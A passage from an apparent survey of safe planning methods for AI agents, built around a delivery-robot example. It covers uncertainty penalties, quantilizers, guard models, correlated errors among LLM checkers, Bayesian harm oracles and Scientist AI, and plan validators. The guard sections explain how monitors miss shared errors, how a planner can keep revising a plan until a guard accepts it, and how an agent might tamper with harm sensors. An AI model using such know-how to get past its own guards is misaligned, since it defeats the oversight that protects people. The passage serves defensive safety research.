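A penalty based on disagreement works only if the copies of the predictor disagree where they are wrong. They learn from the same data, so they may all wrongly predict, for example, that the corridor's fire door will be open. They then barely disagree, so the penalty is close to zero.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that disagreement usually correlates strongly with prediction error outside the training data, but that penalties often do harm when the uncertainty estimate is inaccurate. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) measured how inaccurate the estimate can get by training three copies of a predictor on a simulated task in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block, then comparing the copies' disagreement with the real error in the block's position.

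In familiar situations, disagreement was a fair guide to the error one step ahead (rank correlation 0.56), but by 15 steps ahead the correlation had dropped to 0.22. For sequences of actions unlike those in the training data, the error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large as usual, but the disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. This test is the closest to an untried plan, and a penalty based on disagreement would have been much too small.

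The result was worse when the environment changed. On a slippery floor, the error rose to 2.8 times its usual size while disagreement fell by about a quarter. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13%. Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the predictors hardly using the block's past motion. Each predictor received three successive images, but replacing the earlier two with duplicates of the latest changed its error by only a few percent. Friction had never varied in training, so learning to detect it would not have reduced the predictors' training error. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied set of copies would not help, because disagreement between copies cannot reflect information that none of them uses. They tested one task with three lightly trained copies, though a fully trained predictor also hardly used the block's past motion.

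Penalizing uncertainty can be a mistake even when the uncertainty is measured accurately. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot steering around fixed and moving obstacles. The share of runs that ended in a collision rose from 26% with no penalty to 34% with the strongest penalty. With 200 runs per setting, some of this rise may be chance, but there is no sign that the penalty helped. It pushed the robot towards places where its motion was easy to predict, which can include paths close to an obstacle. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't see everything relevant and where a small change of path can turn success into failure.

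### Training against an adversarial predictor

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid uncertainty estimates altogether, because these can be unreliable for neural networks. They set up a game between the policy and the predictor. The policy learns to get a high predicted return, and the predictor learns to give that policy a low one while still matching the log. In each round, the predictor's training minimizes

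λĴ(π) − average log-probability of the recorded outcomes.

The second term keeps the forecasts accurate where the log has data, but only the first term applies elsewhere, and it makes the forecasts pessimistic. The forecast for the delivery robot's known route would stay near 0.50, while the forecast for the shortcut would fall until the robot avoided the shortcut.

In theory, if realizability holds, the worst forecast consistent with the data is very likely to be a lower bound on the true return. The resulting policy should also do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. It may do much worse than policies that take actions outside the data, because an adversarial predictor could in principle forecast disaster for all such actions, like the "hell" that kept AIXI from exploring. The practical method only approximates the worst case.

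On the 12 running and hopping datasets, Rigter and colleagues' RAMBO averaged 69, compared with 58 without its adversarial training, though on some datasets it did best without that training. Choosing RAMBO's settings without access to the true environment lowered the average only to 65, which is encouraging for anyone who can't run trials. Newer methods have scored higher, including VIPO with 84. In six mazes, RAMBO averaged only 11, compared with 63 for IQL, which has no predictor and stays close to recorded actions.

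### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Engineers can require the agent to choose actions similar to those in the log, where they can measure the predictor's errors. Janner and colleagues derived a bound that shows why this helps. Let ε_m be the predictor's error on recorded behaviour and ε_π the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and the recorded ones. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the true return falls short of the predicted return by at most

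2γ(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4ε_π/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 and ε_m = 0.01, the bound on the shortfall is 1.8 if the policy copies the recorded behaviour exactly. If the policy changes by 0.05, the bound rises to 21.8, although no return can be higher than 10. The guarantee is therefore useful only for policies that stay very close to the recorded behaviour. Real predictors do better than the bound implies, and Janner and colleagues found that their error grew more slowly with distance from the recorded behaviour when they had more training data.

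The restriction helps when the recorded behaviour is already good. A robot that has to stay close to a log of clumsy driving will also drive clumsily. Ni and colleagues divided 33 datasets by the quality and variety of the recorded behaviour and compared their own method with a range of cautious ones. Their method was among the best on only 3 of the 15 datasets with reasonably skilled but narrow behaviour, compared with 5 of the 11 with poor behaviour and 5 of the 7 with reasonably skilled and more varied behaviour.

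Familiar actions are not necessarily safe either. The porters often opened the loading-bay door, so a rule that allows common actions would let the robot open it too, even though the robot lacks the porters' radios. A plan can also combine familiar steps in an order that nobody has tried, so the restriction has to apply to the situations a plan leads to as well as to each action.

### Regularizing the planner

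A planner can overfit by finding shortcuts that exist only in the predictor. Bhamidipaty and colleagues credit Jiang and colleagues with first formalizing this problem, in 2015. Jiang and colleagues proposed planning with a shorter effective horizon when data are scarce, even if the designers care about rewards beyond that horizon.

Suppose one plan earns a reward of 1 after five steps, and another has a predicted reward of 2 after 60 steps. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.95 and 1.09, so the planner chooses the distant reward. With γ = 0.9, they are worth 0.59 and 0.004, so it chooses the near one. The lower γ protects the agent if the distant reward is a prediction error, but makes it miss the larger reward if the prediction is right. It also doesn't protect against errors in the first few steps, such as failing to predict that a robot will hit a glass door just ahead.

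The 2026 theorem on safe horizons also supports this advice, because a less accurate predictor has a shorter safe horizon. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, whereas cutting predicted sequences short replaces those rewards with an estimate that might be too high.

### Quantilizers

All the restrictions so far rely on the predictor, on an estimate of its error, or on how closely a plan resembles past behaviour. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a rule whose safety guarantee holds however wrong the predictor is. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans a careful human operator might choose. It ranks these actions by predicted return and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

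Let P(x) be the probability of action x under the trusted distribution and Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so Q(x) is never more than P(x)/q. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a definition that preserves this property when several actions tie at the cut-off. If c(x) is the expected harm from action x, and is never negative, then

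Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x)c(x).

With q = 0.1 and an expected harm of 0.001 under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01. The expected harm reaches that limit only if all the harm comes from actions in the top tenth. Demski and Garrabrant compare this kind of selection to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. In the earlier example of a million movement plans, a planner that checked them all would choose the one that hits the glass door. If the trusted distribution gives every plan the same probability, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose that plan once in 100,000 decisions on average.

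Taking the best of ten random draws from the trusted distribution gives the same bound, because the planner can choose an action only if it is among the ten. In both cases the trusted distribution has to be over whole plans, not single steps. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, the factors for each step multiply, and a harmful ten-step sequence could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

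The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. If a tenth of the distribution's plans are harmful and the predictor overrates them all, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may choose a harmful plan every time. The distribution may also contain too few plans that work. If only one plan in a million solves the task, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will choose such a plan at most once in 100,000 attempts on average. Choosing one reliably would require a q of about one in a million, and the limit on expected harm would then be a million times the baseline, too high to give any protection.

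*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could adjust its own cut-off as it gains experience. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that limiting optimization in this way would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. That prediction is about agents in general, though, and for a robot whose operators already deliver most parcels safely, choosing among the best tenth of their plans could still be a useful improvement.

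Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. The obvious source is records of human behaviour, which can understate the harm an agent would do by copying that behaviour. The porters lost 20 parcels in 1,000 days at the loading bay, an average of 0.02 a day. With q = 0.1, an engineer might conclude that the robot would lose at most 0.2 a day. But the predictor gives the door a 96% chance of success, compared with 80% for the known route, and the porters used the door on 56% of days. The top tenth therefore consists entirely of opening the door, and the robot would lose 0.4 parcels a day, twice the supposed limit. The engineer has to measure the baseline harm with the robot choosing at random from the porters' actions and without access to their radios.

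## Using a second predictor as a guard

A planner restricted to familiar plans still relies on its predictor to choose among them. Engineers can add a guard, a component that estimates how much harm a proposed action would do and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Most guards are also learned predictors, so they make mistakes too. The protection a guard adds depends on its accuracy and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the predictor it checks.

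Suppose the delivery robot's predictor fails to recognize 10% of harmful actions, and the guard also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the guard catches 90% of the harmful actions that the predictor missed, so 1% of harmful actions get past both. If the guard misses 60% of the actions that the predictor missed, 6% get past both. If it misses all of them, 10% get past both, the same as with no guard.

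Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two predictors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful actions, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both predictors have a 10% miss rate, their joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A joint miss rate of 6% therefore means a correlation of about 0.56. Engineers can reduce joint misses by making the predictors' errors less alike or the predictors more accurate. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each predictor's miss rate from 10% to 7% would reduce the joint rate to 2.8%.

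These figures assume a fixed set of actions, but a planner may keep revising a plan until the guard accepts it. If the planner tries 100 harmful variants of a plan, and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past both predictors, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. If each variant has a 6% chance, that chance rises to over 99%. A guard therefore protects much better if the planner must stop after a few rejections.

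### Language models that check their own plans

The easiest guard to add to a language-model agent is the same model with a different prompt. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. GPT-4 proposed a solution to a puzzle, judged in a separate prompt whether the solution was correct, and tried again if it judged the solution wrong, for up to 15 rounds. The puzzles were making 24 from four numbers, colouring a network so that no two neighbours match, and stacking blocks in a required order. A fourth set contained the block puzzles with misleading names for the actions.

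| Puzzle | Solved with one answer | Solved with self-checking | Wrong solutions the check accepted | Correct solutions the check rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 | 5% | 3% | 10% | 21% |
| Colouring a network | 16% | 2% | 7% | 96% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 55% | 19% | 15% |
| Stacking blocks, disguised | 4% | 0% | 0.5% | 97% |

On the disguised puzzles, the check accepted only 2 of 397 wrong solutions, but it also rejected 100 of 103 correct ones. Assessing a guard therefore requires both error rates. When a program that applies the puzzle's rules did the checking instead, GPT-4 solved 36%, 38%, 60% and 10% of the puzzles in the four sets.

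Newer results are much better. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave the model the rules for each action and told it to go through its plan step by step, checking that each action was allowed and working out the resulting situation. On puzzles with three to five blocks, self-checking raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3%, and that of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. When Gemini checked each plan five times and took the majority verdict, it did almost as well as with a faultless checker. The smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on the block puzzles. All these models date from 2024, and models have become far more capable since, so GPT-4's failures are weak evidence of what a current model can check.

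Both experiments used puzzles with complete, known rules. A model that checks a block plan can find violations by comparing each step with the rules in its prompt. Nobody can give the robot's model a complete set of rules for a corridor that no robot has entered. There, a self-check, like any consistency check, can catch slips in reasoning but not a false belief that the plan and the check share. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model's self-critique may defend an unsafe plan that the model produced.

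### Errors that different models share

A guard from another developer may still make the same errors as the predictor it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. For another 349 models on a different set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

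The 60% in this study covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 60% in the robot example measures how often the guard misses an action that the predictor has already missed. If the only possible answers are "harmful" and "harmless", two models that are both wrong always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. For yes-or-no answers, and leaving aside how confident the models are, their measure is

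κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases if their errors were independent. If they agree on 92%, κ is 0.56, which equals the correlation in the robot example, where both predictors miss the same 6% of harmful actions and recognize the same 86%. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

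They also had nine models grade other models' answers without access to the correct ones. Every grader gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Kim, Garg and colleagues found a related bias, in which graders overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A grader that relies on its own answer will mark a correct answer wrong when its own is wrong. A weak guard might similarly block a strong agent's good plans.

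Pairing models from different developers can make their errors less similar but only slightly reduce how often both fail. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using a small classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so engineers should measure how often a particular pair fails together rather than choose a guard by its developer.

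Engineers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as that the fire door is open and that it is closed. One of the claims must be false, so if both models accept both, they share an error. Suppose the engineers test 100 such pairs, and both models accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the engineers can count six shared errors. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, and the engineers can't tell from the answers alone that the models haven't agreed on the truth.

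A guard can also fail because the agent is more capable than the guard. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to check other models' answers to school math problems. The checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion, because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. Developers who upgrade an agent without upgrading its guard may lose much of the guard's protection.

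Using a different model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small model from a third developer did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The comparison is less certain because the original output of the Claude reviews no longer exists.

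### The most cautious plausible theory

A guard that gives a single estimate of harm can hide disagreement between explanations that fit the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that accounts for this disagreement by considering many theories, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm.

They compare the theories to a committee of wise people who all explain the data equally well, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the right member may be outvoted. The highest estimate of harm on the committee can't be lower than the right member's, so acting on it is safe. But some imaginable theory predicts disaster for every action, so the guard has to ignore theories that have become implausible. It measures plausibility by the posterior probability, which Bayes' rule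 gives as

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

Suppose engineers have three theories about the service corridor. They put a humidity sensor at the entrance that reads "dry" or "damp" each day. A leaking pipe would make damp readings more common, and an open lift shaft would make them even more common.

| Theory | Prior probability | Chance of a dry reading | Chance that entering damages the robot |
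|---|---|---|---|
| Sound floor | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Leaking pipe | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Open shaft | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The guard blocks the corridor if its estimate of harm is above 0.10. It could calculate this estimate in several ways:

- An averaging guard takes the average of the three chances of harm, weighted by the theories' posteriors.
- An independent-data guard multiplies each theory's posterior by its chance of harm, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's chance of harm.
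- A dependent-data guard ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. Here α is 0.004.

| Dry readings in a row | Posterior of the open shaft | Averaging guard's estimate | Independent-data guard's estimate | Dependent-data guard's estimate |
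|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The averaging guard lets the robot in after one dry reading, when the chance that the shaft is open is still almost 6%. The independent-data guard lets it in after four dry readings, and the dependent-data guard after six.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for each of the two cautious guards. The independent-data guarantee requires every observation to be an independent draw from the same distribution. The true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero, and no two theories may give the same probabilities to all observations. Under these conditions, the posterior converges on the true theory. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a larger product of posterior and harm probability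 only if it predicts a higher chance of harm. From some point on, the guard's estimate is therefore never below the true chance of harm, but the theorem doesn't establish when that point comes. If the shaft is open, there is a 2.6% chance of four dry readings in a row, after which the independent-data guard would let the robot in.

An agent's observations are rarely independent because they depend on its earlier actions, but the dependent-data guarantee covers this case. The true theory generates the evidence, so the reciprocal of its posterior never rises on average. A gambler in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a probability δ of ever multiplying the stake by 1/δ. For the same reason, the true theory's posterior has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guard keeps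 the true theory at every step and its estimate is never too low. In the example, the least likely theory has a prior of 0.10, so a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which is why 0.004 works.

The guarantee prevents underestimates of harm but not overestimates. Suppose an open shaft had no effect on the humidity at the entrance. The readings could then never rule out a shaft, and the dependent-data guard would block the corridor forever, even if the floor was sound. Similarly, if the "hell" that kept AIXI on a bad policy had a high enough prior, this guard would block every departure from that policy. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

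### Tests with exploding slot machines

The researchers tested their guards on a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has or lacks each of ten features. A hidden pattern determines which features pay, and a machine's average reward is the number of paying features it has. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible patterns as equally likely and learns from each reward. It tries to earn high rewards, but if a reward exceeds a certain limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. A game lasts at most 25 plays, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

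With α close to 0, the dependent-data guard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the averaging guard. The independent-data guard was very cautious, although the assumptions behind its guarantee don't hold in the game.

A 95% guarantee in this game requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and at that level the guard allows very little. At larger values of α, the guard underestimated the danger less often than the theorem allows, but most of its overestimates were for fairly safe actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guard with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

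Even a guard that had learned the true pattern could fail if its threshold was too high. If it allowed every action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion, an agent that took a 10% risk on each of 25 plays would have a 93% chance of triggering at least one. Engineers therefore have to consider the risk over the whole task, not only the risk of each action, when they set the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that might tamper with the records of harm. As long as a robot's collision sensor works, the theories "harm means a collision" and "harm means a recorded collision" fit the data equally well, and a guard with a small enough α keeps both. If the theory about real collisions also counts disabling the sensor as harm, the guard can block the first attempt to do so without any earlier example of tampering.

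Computing the posterior exactly is impractical for anything much larger than this game. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate it. That would bring back the original problem, because the network could be wrong and an agent could learn to exploit its errors.

### Scientist AI

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers how developers could train such a network without giving it goals of its own. The proposed design, called Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data.

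The training data distinguish facts from claims. If a company says its product is safe, the data record that the company said so, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether that is true. This is meant to let the predictor explain what people say without imitating their goals and biases.

Developers also never reward the predictor for what happens after somebody uses its answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. The predictor can still forecast the effects of actions, including its own answers. For example, a forecast of either 90% or 10% would come true if it appeared on the screen in the porters' room. Rewarding the predictor for deliveries would train it to influence the porters. In Scientist AI, separate code chooses between the two forecasts using a rule people can inspect.

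In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the Canadian nonprofit behind the design, says it expects to use the predictor to monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding software compares these estimates with fixed limits.

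In the formal version, the guard compares the probability of harm with and without the action. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and blocks the action if the log-odds rise by a set threshold or more. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard blocks an action that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds rise by 0.70. It allows an action that raises the chance from 40% to 50%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.41, even though this action adds ten times as much expected harm. Engineers may also want to limit the absolute increase in probability.

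The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with its guard would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, over the whole period of use, by more than a chosen limit. The comparison is with a system that never answers. The theorem states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The researchers group the possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

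The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice, so the safety case depends on the argument that both are small. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. They argue that C is small because training doesn't reward causing harm, and so should not favour such a pattern. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

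The argument that R is small is strongest if each underestimate requires a separate error. If a harm required 20 underestimates, each with an independent probability of 10%, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But one false belief can cause all of them. A predictor that doesn't represent the open lift shaft will underestimate the danger of every plan that passes it, even if the predictor has no hidden goal.

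The paper leaves such cases out. Its argument concerns predictors that develop goals of their own, and honest mistakes from too little data or computing power lie outside its scope. It measures danger by the ideal posterior for the available data and not by the real world. If the data contain no sign of the shaft, the ideal posterior may underestimate the danger too. The argument also relies on several other assumptions:

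- Realizability holds, so at least one theory that the predictor can express is correct.
- The ideal posterior would itself make a safe guard over the whole period of use. Many actions that are acceptable one at a time could add up to a serious risk.
- Nobody has chosen the data in order to steer the predictor towards a particular outcome.
- Developers can label facts and claims reliably. The paper specifies what the labelling must achieve but gives no complete procedure for it.

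For the delivery robot, this argument gives engineers some reason to expect that the guard's forecast about the corridor isn't aimed at getting the robot to go there, but no reason to think the forecast is correct.

### One model as both agent and guard

Engineers could also use one model as both agent and guard. Scientist AI allows this, because the code that plans actions can call the same predictor that checks them.

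The main attraction of using a single model to both plan and check is that the planner and the checker don't compete. If developers reward an agent for plans that get past a separate guard and then score well, they train it to find the guard's errors. The guard may also fall behind as the agent becomes more capable, as GPT-4o mini did with larger models. With a single model, any improvement in planning also improves the checking. The model could in principle use whatever it works out about a plan's consequences to check the plan, but getting a model to report what it has worked out is an unsolved problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

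The main drawback is that the agent and the guard share all their false forecasts. If both miss the same 10% of harmful actions, their errors have a correlation of 1 and the guard catches none of those actions. Starting a new conversation doesn't make a language model's errors independent of its earlier ones. In Song's experiment, Claude scored 28.6% on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided when it reviewed its work in a new session, and 27.1% when it did so in the original session. The difference was not significant.

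A guard that shares the planner's predictor can still help if the reward is at fault. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that a fast route would deliver the parcel and knock over a porter, but the reward counts only parcels. The planner picks this route, and the guard blocks it because it uses the same forecast to estimate injuries. If the forecast misses the collision, the guard allows the route.

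Using a single model doesn't completely remove the contest either. Suppose the planner picks the highest-scoring plan whose estimated harm is below the guard's threshold. A wide search will favour plans whose harm the predictor underestimates, just as it favours plans whose return the predictor overestimates, even though nobody trained the planner to deceive the guard.

One model is therefore better when the main worry is that the agent will learn to outwit its guard, and two are better when the main worry is a false forecast. In the second case, the guard needs information that the agent's predictor lacks. A guard trained on data from another company's robots in similar corridors might recognize a hazard missing from this robot's log, but a different model trained on the same log probably would not. Lu and Bengio recommend adding partly independent controls even around Scientist AI.

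### Does the bound assume what it should prove?

The Bayesian guarantees require the true theory to be on the guard's list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online note, objects that engineers could confirm this only if they already knew that the guard's model of the world was adequate, which is what they wanted the guarantee to establish. The note adds that if the true theory is missing, not even a weaker guarantee holds.

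The corridor example shows that the objection is right about the fallback. Suppose a thin cover hides the shaft and keeps damp air out. The cover would break under the robot's weight, so entering still has a 90% chance of damaging the robot, but the sensor gives dry readings 80% of the time, as it would over a sound floor. None of the three theories describes this situation. As the readings accumulate, the posterior converges on the sound floor, and all three guards come to estimate the chance of damage at 1%.

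Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the posterior settles on the theories whose predictions come closest to the truth. That doesn't help here, because the sound-floor theory predicts the humidity readings perfectly while its estimate of the harm is 90 times too low. For the same reason, checking how well the theories fit the data would sometimes reveal that the true theory is missing, but not in this case.

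Assuming that the list includes the true theory is weaker than assuming an adequate model of the world, so the objection goes too far in equating them. Engineers have to think of the true theory to include it, but they don't have to know that it is true. Suppose they add the covered shaft as a fourth theory with a prior of 5%. If the readings keep matching a sound floor, the posterior of the covered shaft settles at about 8%, and the dependent-data guard keeps blocking the corridor. The guard's estimate is also high enough whenever one of the theories it keeps predicts at least the true amount of harm, even if that theory is wrong about everything else.

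A longer list of theories makes the guard more cautious. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues defend realizability by letting the predictor express theories in natural language, mathematics and computer code, so that the list can include every known scientific model. This makes it more plausible that the true theory is on the list, but it also lowers that theory's prior. Suppose a theory's prior halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, and the shortest correct theory takes 100 bits. Its prior is then about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 4 × 10⁻³². The guard would have to keep a vast number of theories that fit the data, including short ones that predict disaster for every untried action, so it would allow almost no new actions.

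The objection therefore shows where the bound stops applying, but doesn't refute it. In the slot-machine game, the researchers know that the list is complete, so the guarantee holds. In a real building, engineers can list the hazards they know of, and the guard will protect the robot from those hazards even if nobody knows in advance which of them are present. That is useful, but much weaker than a guarantee about the corridor, because nobody can confirm that the list is complete. The note says that it isn't refuting the research programme.

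More humidity readings would not help determine whether the covered shaft exists, because they would be the same either way. Somebody has to inspect the corridor floor to rule it out.

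## Checks that do not depend on a learned predictor

Someone who inspects the floor of the service corridor can find an open lift shaft even if every learned forecast misses it. Other checks replace all or part of the forecast with sources such as written rules, sensor readings, physical equations or a person's knowledge. Any of these can be wrong too, so engineers need to know what each check relies on and which errors it catches.

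### Testing a plan against written rules

A validator is an ordinary program that tests a plan against written rules. Researchers usually write the rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects (what the action changes). For the delivery robot, the preconditions for driving through the fire door might be that the robot is at the door and the door is open. The effect is that the robot is in the passage behind the door.

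The standard validator, VAL, starts from a list of facts and goes through the plan one action at a time, checking each action's preconditions and then updating the facts. VAL identifies the first action whose preconditions fail, as *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes.

A language model can use a validator's report to repair its plan. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) gives an example from a text game, in which a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command was invalid. The validator identified that command and listed the valid ones, including one for taking the spork from the chest. The model's next plan used that command and reached the goal.

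*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed having language models suggest plans and external checkers or people vet them. A correct checker never accepts an invalid plan. But *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) points out that the system can only find a valid plan if the language model eventually suggests one.

In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) measured how much a validator helped o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. With the validator, the model could make up to ten attempts at each task.

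| Task | Solved alone | Solved with a validator | Cost alone | Cost with a validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking 6 to 20 blocks | 24% | 98% | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 13% | 44% | $43 | $203 |
| Planning a holiday | 10% | 65% | $68 | $432 |
| Scheduling a trip to ten cities | 4% | 16% | $131 | $535 |

The researchers also gave the model 100 block puzzles that had no solution. It recognized 27 as impossible and produced full plans for 54, all of which a validator would have rejected.

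Newer models produce valid plans far more often. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 360 new planning tasks and counted only plans that passed VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, GPT-5 solved 205 and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 234. With every name in the tasks replaced by a random string, Gemini still solved 231. The conventional programs ran on one processor core and typically took seconds, while the language models needed large computing clusters.

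These tasks come with complete rules, but most real buildings don't. A validator catches plans that break its rules, but it accepts a plan that crosses the lift shaft if no rule mentions the shaft. Developers increasingly have language models write the rules, and the models make mistakes. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) examined 27 errors from failed attempts at household tasks. About a third were wrong or missing preconditions or effects, such as a rule that let an agent put down an object it wasn't holding.

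Such mistakes are easy to overlook because faulty rules can still produce a plan. *Planetarium* (2024) found that language models wrote many planning problems that a program could solve but that didn't match the task. In *Text2World* (2025), a language model that checked written rules for errors of meaning was right 55% of the time, close to chance.

Engineers can test new planning rules by running plans through them. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses plans already known to work. If the rules reject a step, a precondition may be wrong or an earlier effect may be missing. If every step passes but the plan misses its goal, an effect is probably wrong. *SPAR* (2025) also checks whether plans that work under the new rules work under rules known to be correct.

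The delivery robot's log can supply plans for the first of these tests, but that test can't detect a missing precondition, because a plan that works will also pass rules that are too lenient. The second test can detect one, but nobody has a correct set of rules for the corridor to check the plan against, so the engineers would have to try the plan there.

### Acting only on observed facts

Even with the right rules, a validator has to know whether the fire door is open. If a learned predictor supplies that fact and is wrong, the plan will pass validation and fail at the door. Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, prevents this by keeping observed facts and predicted facts in separate lists. The method works as follows:

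1. A language model proposes several plans and lists the facts that each one needs.
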